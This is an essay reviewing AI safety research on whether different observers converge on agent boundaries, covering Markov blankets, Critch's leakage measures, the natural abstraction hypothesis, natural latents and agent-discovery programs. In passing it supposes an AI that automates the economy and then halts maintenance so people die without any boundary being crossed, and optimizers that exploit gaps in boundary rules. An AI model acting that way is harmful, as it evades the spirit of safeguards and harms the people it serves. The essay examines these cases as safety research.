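# Agent boundaries as natural abstractions: whether different observers converge on them

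## The proposal that convergence picks out the right boundaries

AI safety researchers use "boundary" to mean a division of the world into an agent and everything else, together with the parts through which the two affect each other. Some hope to make powerful AI systems safer by having them respect people's boundaries, much as assault law protects people's bodies without first settling what they want from life. But a person has a great many boundaries, so it is unclear which ones the systems should respect.

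Observers could draw different boundaries around a woman reading on a train. One follows her skin. But someone who tugs her sleeve seems to have touched her, so perhaps her clothes belong inside. A biologist might exclude her gut bacteria, which have their own genomes. Her phone arguably belongs inside, since it holds her appointments and much of what she would otherwise have to remember. For a census clerk, the unit is her household, which pays one rent and shares one kitchen.

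The rule "do not cross an agent's boundary" forbids nothing in particular until somebody chooses where the boundary lies, because almost any act crosses some possible boundaries and not others. This is the many-boundaries problem. If a machine deletes the notes on a woman's phone, it breaks the rule if her boundary includes the phone, but not if it stops at her skin. If the machine gets her sister evicted from the flat they share, it crosses the boundary of the household but not that of the woman's body. The problem is worst when the machine is an optimizer, a system that searches over possible actions or plans for the one that scores best on some objective. The choice of boundary determines which plans remain open to the search, and a tightly drawn boundary leaves many of them open.

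One proposal is that some boundaries are privileged, rather than set by decree, because very different observers arrive at them. An observer is anything that learns a model of the world from data: a person, an animal, a trained network or an idealised Bayesian reasoner (one that revises its probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require). Suppose a toddler, a crow and an image model all treated a seated woman as one thing, and none of them treated the woman plus the left half of her seat as one thing. That would be some reason to count her body, rather than the combination, as the right unit.

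The phrase "a natural abstraction of boundaries" comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he conjectured that there is a set of features of the world's future course that people can understand, and that keeping all of them near zero would make human survival very likely. He was optimistic largely because Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had recently made progress toward formalizing such an abstraction. He has since labelled the draft largely outdated, but he has kept the idea. In a written dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin and davidad agreed that much of safety, though not all, would follow if one could locate and protect the important boundaries in the world. They also agreed that the Markov blanket, a statistical notion of enclosure, is a natural abstraction for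 locating them. However, davidad mainly intends people to help build the machine's list of entities, so he does not rely entirely on the machine finding the boundaries unaided.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) collects Critch's examples of boundaries, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a firewall and a national border. Critch does not count every constraint or social norm as a boundary, and he thinks boundaries probably match natural divisions in the world better than preferences or utility functions do. The fence and the border fit that claim poorly, since law and custom played a large part in where they were placed.

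Convergence appeals to people who work on safety for a reason davidad gives in the same compilation. He wants a safety property that can be stated relative to "alien and shifting predictive ontologies", meaning whatever concepts a machine turns out to have. If the machine has to arrive at the same boundary, nobody needs to translate that boundary again each time the machine's model of the world changes.

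His phrase, however, could mean either that all sorts of observers acquire the general concept of a boundary, or that they agree about particular boundaries, such as where this woman ends. A protective rule requires agreement about particular boundaries, which a shared concept doesn't guarantee. Two surveyors may have the same concept of a property line and still disagree about where one runs.

### Entropy, independence and blankets

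Stating this exactly requires some information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is, in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). In a town where it rains on half of all mornings, tomorrow morning's weather has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. In a desert town where it rains one morning in a hundred, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, because the guess "dry" is nearly always right.

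Mutual information is how much learning one quantity reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose a neighbour in the rainy town carries an umbrella on nine in ten wet mornings and one in ten dry ones. Seeing whether she has it removes about 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather. If she decided by tossing a coin, seeing her would remove none.

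A second neighbour is just as reliable and decides on his own whether to carry an umbrella. The two umbrellas share about 0.32 bits of information, so seeing one makes the other more likely. But for someone who already knows the weather, seeing one umbrella doesn't help predict the other. The umbrellas, X and Y, are conditionally independent given the weather, Z, which is written I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

A clerk in a windowless office cannot see the weather, but she sees that umbrellas tend to arrive on the same days. She can reasonably suppose that the weather explains this pattern. For her, the weather is a latent variable, a quantity that is not observed directly but that a model uses to explain what is observed.

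A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside: I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, gives the example of a light that shines on someone's eyes, which then send signals to the brain. If the light affects the brain only through the eyes, an observer who knew everything that had happened at the eyes would learn nothing more about the brain by inspecting the lamp. Real blankets are imperfect. Lakin mentions airborne viruses and brain waves that spread beyond the head. Leakage is information that passes between inside and outside without going through the boundary, and its size in bits is roughly the value of I(inside; outside | blanket). Critch allows for leakage in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), where he defines a boundary as an "approximate directed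 (dynamic) Markov blanket".

Blankets do not solve the many-boundaries problem on their own. The membrane of each of the woman's cells comes fairly close to being a blanket. So does her skin with its sense organs, and so, more loosely, do the doors, phones and letterbox of her household. The philosopher Andy Clark writes in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the Markov property in biological agents picks out neither a unique boundary nor a stationary one. Clark welcomes this because he is defending the view that minds can extend into the body and its surroundings, which fits a boundary that moves out to include the phone and later moves back. But it is a problem for anyone who has to write a rule for a machine. Preferring whichever blanket leaks least would not obviously help, because a space capsule may well seal better than an astronaut's skin, and nobody takes the capsule for the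 agent.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Convergence is supposed to do the choosing that blankets leave undone. The general claim behind it belongs to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, states the hypothesis that a wide variety of learners in the same world come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, including those humans use. He divides it into three parts:

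- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.

Wentworth's examples of abstractability are mostly mechanical. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but the angle through which it has turned is all one needs to know about it to predict the rest of the gearbox. A gas in a box can be summarized by its energy, its volume and the number of particles, because chaotic collisions wipe out all other information about where the particles were. Given such summaries, the details of one system are conditionally independent of the details of another far away. He thinks this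 matters for AI because people care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their models of the world, and hardly at all about the positions of particles. If a machine had the same latent variables, people could at least tell it which things they care about.

Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as closer to a mathematical one. In 2021 he wrote that even the tools for testing the hypothesis did not exist. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved some of his theoretical results and criticised the programme's progress, objecting among other things that several key claims lacked theoretical support. In reply, Wentworth basically agreed, and admitted that intuitions from physics had led him to treat "deterministic" constraints as necessarily low-dimensional. Theorems about natural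 latents have since given conditions under which two observers' concepts must correspond. But *An Ontology of Representations* objects that proving something about latent variables with a certain property does not show that the important variables in the real world generally have that property.

The hypothesis would favor a boundary around the woman on the train because her body travels as a unit, so a short summary of it supports many predictions elsewhere. A passenger who wants to know whether her seat will come free needs to know where she is going, but not where her blood cells are. A grouping of her and half a seat has no such summary, since the two parts separate at her station. But her household has a short summary too, since an electricity company can predict its next monthly bill from a few numbers. The hypothesis therefore seems to rule out arbitrary boundaries but leave several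 sensible ones.

The discussion under Wentworth's post reached much the same difficulty. One commenter distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which short summaries work, from a "unique" one, on which there is only one natural set of them. The commenter believed only the first, citing the different abstractions used in different languages and academic fields. Wentworth replied to a related objection that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so none lies arbitrarily close to another. Islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one will not have intuitive notions of it that are only slightly different. He allowed that people may also use coarser or finer abstractions, each of them unambiguous. If he is right, observers don't have to choose from a continuum of slightly different boundaries. But a person, a person with their phone,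 and a household could all still be natural abstractions, and choosing between them would require a criterion other than naturalness.

Another question is why agreement between observers should privilege the boundaries they agree on. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* draws an analogy with crabs, which have the same form despite coming from separate lineages. Their separate origins would explain differences between them, but the resemblance needs another explanation. Agreement about concepts would likewise need an explanation even if every observer drew boundaries for its own purposes. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth's explanation is that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker explanation, that learners agree when they face similar data under similar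 pressures. It suggests that aliens who live at our scale and act in similar environments would have categories resembling agents and boundaries, but that such agreement may be fragile when the architecture or training changes. If so, a new machine could lack a boundary shared by every observer examined so far.

### Convergence, match and restraint

A safety proposal based on these ideas depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. The convergence claim is that different observers arrive at the same boundaries. The match claim is that these boundaries are the ones worth protecting. The restraint claim is that an optimizer that recognizes the same boundaries will be limited by them.

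An observer who knows enough about an agent's internal state is an awkward case for the convergence claim. In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin remarks that other agents count as sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you had a detailed enough brain scan of a person and the means to simulate it, you would no longer need to treat them as a closed unit, and the boundary "falls apart". A very capable machine is the observer most likely to have this ability, and also the one whose agreement matters most.

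Even if every observer converged on the human body as the boundary, protecting it could still fail to protect people. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people have lost the ability to run it themselves, and then stops all maintenance. People die out because they can no longer support themselves, although the AI never crosses anyone's skin. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be theft, and therefore a violation. That may be right, but it moves the protected boundary from the body to agreements, and evidence that observers converge on bodies would not show that they converge on agreements. Observers may not converge at all on other boundaries that people want to protect. A comment on the 2024 dialogue gives the examples of property rights and the sovereignty of municipalities,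 whose boundaries are set by culture and local law and vary wildly.

An observer may violate a boundary even when observers agree on where it lies and the person inside it wants it protected. A pickpocket in the woman's carriage agrees with her about where her coat and bag are, and about which of them she would feel him touch. She would want that boundary protected, but knowing where it lies helps him steal from her. Similarly, a machine can have a concept in its world model without having it in its objective. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's account of why it studies the subject, describes the hope of building a fairly simple optimizer that points at a model's representation of human values, but calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence. Someone would have to point the optimizer at that representation, which would have to stay accurate under optimization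 pressure.

A machine can be made to respect a boundary even if observers do not converge on it. A robotic mower, for example, stops at a wire buried around the lawn, along a line that no passer-by would guess. Convergence matters when the builders cannot specify the boundary because the machine models the world in concepts they cannot read. They then have to rely on the machine to have found the boundary itself.

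## Defining a boundary by information flow, and programs that search for one

Anyone building a machine to find boundaries by itself needs a definition that a program could apply to raw measurements, without labels marking which ones belong to a person. Critch's definition divides a complete description of the world into four parts. The interior, V, is what the boundary encloses. The active boundary, A, consists of the parts that the interior mainly controls, and the passive boundary, P, consists of the parts that the environment mainly controls. The environment, E, is everything else. For the woman on the train, P would include her retinas and eardrums, and A would include her hands and voice.

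Time moves in steps, and a prime marks the next step, so V′ is the interior one step later. With a perfect boundary, the environment can affect the interior only by first changing P, and the interior can affect the environment only by first changing A. Two quantities measure how far a real boundary falls short:

- Infiltration: I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)
- Exfiltration: I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the number of additional bits of information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next interior and actions, for an observer who already knows the system's present state. Radiation that penetrates a woman's skull and alters a neuron, without passing through her senses, increases infiltration. A scanner that reads her thoughts before she acts on them increases exfiltration.

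Both formulas cover a single step. Critch combines the steps into one figure but leaves open whether to take an average, a discounted average or the maximum. The choice matters a great deal for a boundary that leaks 1 bit in one step out of a thousand and nothing in the others. Its average leakage is 0.001 bits, which is nearly perfect, but its maximum is 1 bit, the same as for a boundary that leaks 1 bit at every step.

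Critch also requires the interior and boundary together to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the arrangement going, because he wants to describe living systems and not just sealed containers. He represents this process as a decision rule, which takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so it can predict the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. In this sense, a system survives for as long as its decision rule describes it well.

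Critch also uses the decision rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two paramecia (single-celled organisms) open their membranes to exchange DNA, a lot crosses both boundaries, but he does not count this as a violation if each cell's own decision rule led it to open. He speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because mutual information and causation mean the same thing to very different parties. That would be a reason to expect agreement on the concept of a boundary, but agreement on particular boundaries depends on how many of them satisfy the definition.

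### A coin, a sensor and a lamp

A simple device is enough to test this. At each step, the environment tosses a fair coin. The device's sensor copies the previous toss, its interior copies the sensor's previous value, and its lamp, which is its only action, copies the interior's previous value.

If we treat the sensor as the passive boundary, infiltration is 0 bits. The interior's next state is the sensor's current state, and the lamp's next state is the interior's current state, so an observer who knows the device's present state can predict both exactly without looking at the coin. Exfiltration is also 0 bits, because neither the coin nor the sensor depends on the interior.

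If the sensor is instead treated as part of the environment, the interior still copies it, but the observer no longer knows what it holds, and the older tosses stored in the interior and the lamp don't help predict it. The observer is as uncertain as before a fair coin toss, and looking at the environment removes all of that uncertainty, so infiltration is 1 bit per step. The measure correctly rejects this boundary, which excludes the device's own sensor.

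If we count the first device and a second one, with its own coin, as a single system, infiltration is again 0 bits, because the pair's present state determines everything it will do next. The same is true of a thousand devices, and of the whole universe, which has no outside. The condition about decisions doesn't exclude the pair either, since a rule that tells each part what to copy describes two devices as exactly as it describes one. Low leakage therefore rules out some boundaries but doesn't select one from the rest. The blanket criteria in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* likewise give the mind a boundary that is "nested and multiscale".

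If both devices read the same coin, the measure also accepts boundaries that make no sense. The two sensors always agree, and so do the two interiors, so an observer could group the first device's sensor with the second device's interior and lamp and measure no leakage, although that sensor isn't connected to either of them. Covering one of the sensors would expose the mistake. But Critch's formulas take their probabilities from a distribution over histories of the world, and if nobody covers a sensor in any of those histories, the measure still accepts the grouping. Somebody has to decide which histories to include, and the less happens in them, the more groupings will show no leakage by accident.

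### Boundaries that move

The device does not move, so an observer can define its sensor as a fixed set of variables. Sam Eisenstat, an alignment researcher, objected that this is impossible for an agent that moves in response to events. His colleague Abram Demski wrote up the objection.

Imagine a model of a meadow that divides it into small patches, with a variable for the contents of each patch at each moment. A grasshopper in the meadow hops left or right depending on where a shadow falls. A Markov blanket in the textbook sense is a fixed set of these variables. If the set encloses only the left-hand landing spot, it misses the grasshopper whenever it hops right. If it encloses both spots, there is always some empty grass inside. Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes does not help, because a blanket is a fact about the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. (Once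 an observer knows every value, any part is trivially independent of any other.)

A modeller could avoid the difficulty by adding a variable for the grasshopper's state, wherever the grasshopper is. But the model would then already include the grasshopper as an object, so a Markov blanket would not be needed to find it.

Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow because it covered only "structural" blankets, which cut the model's network of variables in two. More generally, a blanket can be any quantity that makes two chunks of the world independent, even if that quantity doesn't stay in one place. For example, it could be the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is. Critch's definition seems to permit this too, since his four parts are functions of the world's state and need not be distinct regions of space.

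Wentworth's reply defends the claim that moving agents have blankets, but it doesn't explain how to find them. He agreed that the naive version is missing something about where the agent is, although he still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets. Demski pointed out that someone could know that surface temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the surface is. He also worried about cause and effect, because Critch needs to distinguish inputs from outputs, and it is not obvious how to do so for quantities that aren't in the original causal network. One commenter proposed building a coarser causal model on top of the detailed one, such that interventions on the two always correspond. That might work, but somebody would still have to choose the coarser variables. Wentworth's reply also makes the many-boundaries problem larger, because there are far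 more candidates if a blanket can be any function of the world's state than if it has to be a set of places. Natural latents might narrow the choice. These are latent variables that make parts of the world independent and can also be inferred from each part alone.

The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a more basic objection, that blankets belong to models and not to the world. They were criticising the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that describes anything that persists as if it were minimizing its own surprise. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a property of a variable in a network that somebody drew up as a useful simplification. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature on the free energy principle moves from this technical use to treating blankets as boundaries in the world, and so mistakes a feature of the model for a feature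 of what it describes. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on their article, adds that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, and so do not have stable blankets.

Beck and Ramstead (2025) answer in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that many such criticisms apply only to blankets that stay fixed to the same matter, and they offer a program that finds moving ones. They largely concede the point about maps, writing that calling something an object need not have any metaphysical significance, as long as it helps with prediction, generalization and data compression.

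This concession threatens the convergence claim mainly if equally good models of the world contain different blankets. If they all contained the same ones, it would hardly matter to a safety engineer that the blankets were features of the models. Even 20 variables can be assigned to Critch's four parts in over a trillion ways, so any program that looks for boundaries needs some further principle to guide it, and three recent methods each use a different one.

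### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different consequences. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it would not grow if somebody widened the pipe, so it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It can aim left or right, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it aims right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% if it aims left. If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, these figures swap. Given time to learn this, the mouse should start to aim left.

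The method takes as input a list of variables and the results of experiments on them. Each ordinary variable, such as the direction in which the mouse aims, comes with a mechanism, the rule that determines how it depends on the others. The method has three steps.

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms. The mouse's decision rule turns out to respond both to the slipperiness of the ice and to the location of the cheese.
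2. Work out what the system wants for its own sake. If the experimenters arrange that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, it stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Its response to the rule for getting cheese passes the same test, because nothing further depends on the cheese. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice stops having any effects. An arrow that passes both tests is "terminal".
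3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a goal if one runs out. Decisions and goals that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The result is a diagram of who decides what, with what information and for what purpose. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under five demanding assumptions. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every experiment, and the experimenters must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

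The method's results also depend on which variables are listed and how detailed they are. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) say that it discovers agents "given a set of variables". If the list omits a goal, the method labels the causes of that goal as goals, and if it omits a decision, the method labels the effects of that decision as decisions. In one common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each would bring. The method finds two agents in this design when the variables are detailed and one when they are coarser. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

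Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether the process that created it is included. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. However, it is awkward as an account of where an agent ends, because the boundary includes a design process that may have finished years ago.

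*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes the opposite approach and ignores how a system came about. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole situation. A discovery program based on this approach would examine only the machine and look for a way to read its internal states as beliefs about such a problem. Oddly, a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the hidden situation, although it can influence nothing in reality.

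A reader who commented on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* doubted that the causal method can find agents in empirical data. The reader argued that if a modeller cannot alter a mechanism, and knows it only through the variable it governs, then the mechanism "can be anything". This objection has little force in a software simulation, where experimenters can alter whatever they like, and less force for people, who can be told that circumstances have changed. It is more serious for an unfamiliar system that nobody knows how to inform or experiment on, where a method for discovering agents would be most useful.

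### Finding objects in recordings

Beck and Ramstead need no experiments, only passive measurements of many small elements over time, such as the motion of balls or the temperature at points along a fuse, and the number of objects to allow for. They note that every element has some Markov blanket at every moment, so a blanket alone does not make something an object. They therefore add Occam's razor and prefer the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. This resembles Wentworth's idea that natural abstractions are short summaries.

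The program labels each element, at each moment, as environment, boundary or interior. It summarizes each group with a few numbers and fits simple laws for how those numbers change, allowing no direct influence between interior and environment. It then uses the laws to revise the labels and the labels to revise the laws, repeating this until both settle. An element's label can change over time, but the element has to pass through the boundary to get from the interior to the environment. A grasshopper could therefore keep its boundary while hopping from patch to patch, which answers much of Eisenstat's objection. Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times on each system and reported the run that scored best on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes complexity.

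They tested it on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle**, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older program that looks for static blankets always found one object, centred on the middle ball. The new one usually arrived at either of two answers. In the more common answer, the object is whichever balls are moving, the environment is the balls at rest, and the boundary exists only briefly, during collisions. In the other, the resting balls are the boundary, and the moving ball is the object on one side of the cradle and the environment on the other.
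- **A burning fuse.** The best-scoring runs labelled the flame as the object and followed it along the fuse, with a boundary at its front and back. Some other runs settled on the burned section behind the flame as the object.
- **The Lorenz attractor**, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one region for a while and then switches to another. The program labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between.
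- **A simulated cell**, made of particles that attract and repel each other. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects and the program used five: a disordered starting state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus.

The fuse is the most encouraging result, because a flame is a standard example of a thing that keeps none of its matter for long. The other three are harder to use as evidence for privileged boundaries. The program divides Newton's cradle in two different ways. Beck and Ramstead point out that people do too, so the program succeeds if the aim is to imitate human perception, but this also means that the same program can settle on different boundaries given the same recordings. The Lorenz attractor contains only one point, so the "boundary" there separates two kinds of behaviour rather than two things. In the simulated cell, the membrane became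 a different object when it grew whip-like extensions, so a rule that protected the first membrane might not have protected the second.

Some of this may be due to shortcuts in the program, which assumes linear laws and treats anything nonlinear as noise. Beck and Ramstead say that one cannot rely on it for prediction. A better program might merge the two membranes. It might also divide the cell in yet another way, because the simplest description depends on which laws the program can express.

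Gunnar Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery, published in December 2025, looks specifically for agents. It takes an unlabeled table of numbers recorded over time, discards the variables that hardly change, and sorts the rest into clusters by how much information they share. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a little leakage. If the test fails, the program repeats the clustering with fewer clusters. Once the clusters pass, it classifies the variables in each as inputs, outputs or internal states. Zarncke tried it on simulated agents, which were simple controllers sharing an environment.

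Agents that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into one, which the procedure makes hard to avoid. When two agents influence each other, information leaks between their clusters, so the clustering fails the test and the program tries fewer, larger clusters. Putting both agents in one cluster removes the leak, as it would for any two devices that signalled to each other. Agents that behaved identically also merged. Zarncke gives the example of solar panels in different places that all respond to the sun in the same way, which the program counts as one agent. He found this counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense.

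Variables that seldom change also caused trouble, because the program can't place a variable without data on how it changes. If nobody pulled an emergency brake during the recording, for example, the program might not assign the brake to any agent. A hidden common cause can distort the clusters, and an agent that runs on many computers at once may be hard to identify. Zarncke adds that the method needs data from inside an agent, which may be available for an AI system but not for a person. He does not claim that the method can yet find agents in real-world data.

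### Whether the programs would agree

Even giving all three methods the same data would be difficult. Kenton and colleagues' method requires knowing what would happen if the ice were more slippery, and an ordinary recording contains only what did happen. Zarncke says interventions would help settle the causal structure, but he left them out of his program.

Even with suitable data on a simple system, these methods could give different answers. Take two solar panels that tilt towards the sun by the same fixed rule. Critch's measure accepts each panel as a system, and also the pair. Zarncke's program returns one agent. The causal test finds no agent, because if somebody reversed the motors, the panels would keep following the same rule and turn away from the sun. If the test includes the engineers who chose the rule, it finds at least one agent, but most of that agent lies outside the panels.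 Beck and Ramstead's program would probably treat the panels as one object if a single summary described both, though that would depend on how many objects it was set to allow.

These disagreements do not refute the convergence claim, because the three methods address different questions. Beck and Ramstead look for whatever makes the world simpler to describe, so a flame qualifies even though it makes no decisions. Kenton and colleagues look for whatever responds to consequences, and their diagram for the mouse includes a choice and a goal but not the mouse's body. A protective rule needs both kinds of answer, since it has to specify who is making the choices and which parts of the world belong to them, but the methods do not guarantee that the two answers will match.

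Two of the methods could agree in wrongly treating a person and the robot that assists her as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that has the same goal as a person and learns what she wants by watching her choices. Their method assigns all the decisions, hers and the robot's, to a single agent, which they regard as an error and hope to correct. Zarncke's program tends to merge agents that interact, so it might well make the same mistake. An assistant that relied on either method could find no boundary between itself and the person it was helping, and a rule against crossing her boundary would then not limit what it did to her.

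## When two observers' concepts are guaranteed to match

Programs that search for boundaries can disagree because their designers built them on different principles, but under some conditions two observers cannot disagree by much about latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned models of the same environment. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but they may explain it with different latent variables. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, theories can agree on every prediction and still differ in how they explain what they predict. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

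### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable mediates between the parts if they are conditionally independent given it, meaning that once the latent is known, one part gives no further information about the other. For example, the weather mediates between the two neighbours' decisions to carry umbrellas.

A latent variable is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals the bicycle's colour. The weather is not redundant, because someone who sees one umbrella still has roughly 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is raining.

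A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. An observer can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once the observer knows it, the details of one chunk do not help predict the details of a distant one.

The first theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. An observer can compute one copy of R from X₁ alone and another from X₂ alone. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two copies are independent too. But the copies always agree, which independent quantities can do only if neither varies. So an observer who knows M also knows R. In symbols, H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0.

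To prove the theorem about translation, Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latent variables mediate, because a good model ought to explain how the parts are related. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediating latent Bob uses determines it.

Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. That counts as a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ cannot learn anything more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. The umbrella example shows how the guarantee fails without redundancy. If Alice's latent is the weather and Bob's is the first neighbour's umbrella, both models account for the pattern, but nobody can recover the weather from Bob's latent with certainty.

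Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain everything in Alice's, but it may contain much more. If both latents are natural, each agent can compute the other's latent from its own, so the two are the same up to relabelling.

The theorem does not show that Bob will have a separate concept corresponding to Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell reasonably expect that many systems will have such a concept, for two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so it should suit a system with limited memory. It is also the largest possible redundant variable, so it should suit a system that cannot rely on any single input.

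The theorem also covers only the parts of the world about which the agents make the same predictions. A machine that had scanned a passenger's brain would predict her next words better than the people opposite her could. Its concepts might still match theirs where the predictions agree, such as on where her coat is, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere.

### What the guarantee is worth in practice

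Real parts of the world seldom meet the two conditions exactly, so the size of the errors matters. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The coin's bias mediates perfectly between the two batches, since the flips are independent given the bias. The first median is almost redundant, because Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch and someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. In general, after learning a mediator, an observer's remaining uncertainty about a redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.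 Carol began with about 1 bit of uncertainty about the median, so knowing the bias would remove most of it. Counting the two redundancy errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

Almost all of this error comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so around 6% of possible coins are too close to fair to tell which way they are biased, and for those the median is nearly random. The average error can therefore be low even if the guarantee is almost useless in a few cases, which would matter if an optimizer searched for those cases.

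Explicit bounds of this kind address one complaint about Wentworth's earlier mathematics, which is that it relied on infinite limits. Nate Soares, who had pursued the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that a central theorem about redundant information held only for infinitely many variables, and that its conclusion could differ from what happened as a finite system grew. Since the world contains only finitely many windows, Soares did not see how the theorem could explain the concept of a window. Chan, Lang and Jenner had a similar worry. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so information that survives to an infinite distance may leave out most of what people have concepts for. Wentworth agreed with them that finite approximations were the right approach. The 2025 theorem needs only two parts and shows how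 the errors add up.

Soares had a second objection, which the new theorem does not answer. It concerned another of Wentworth's results, the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which shows that if a small summary captures everything a large body of data reveals about some underlying quantity, the data must follow a fairly simple kind of probability distribution. Soares argued that the theorem assumes such a summary exists, when the important question is why they exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. The translation theorem likewise assumes that a natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that one does not always exist. For example, the two umbrellas have no exact natural latent, because they are correlated but neither one fixes anything about the other.

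Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that information theory ignores how hard a computation is. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original from a well-encrypted file, but the file is useless to anyone else without the key. Similarly, Alice's latent could be a function of Bob's that nobody could ever compute. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he was working on how minds represent abstractions. The 2025 paper claims only that translation is possible in principle, so the problem remains. It is serious for anyone who hopes to find the concept of a person inside a machine and use it in a rule.

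Another difficulty was that redundancy has a looser, "stochastic" definition, under which someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other part, even if neither part determines it. For example, the temperature of the gas combined with the result of a private coin toss meets this definition, although no chunk of gas reveals the toss. Dropping the toss leaves an ordinary natural latent. It is much harder to prove that a similar fix always works when the conditions hold only approximately.

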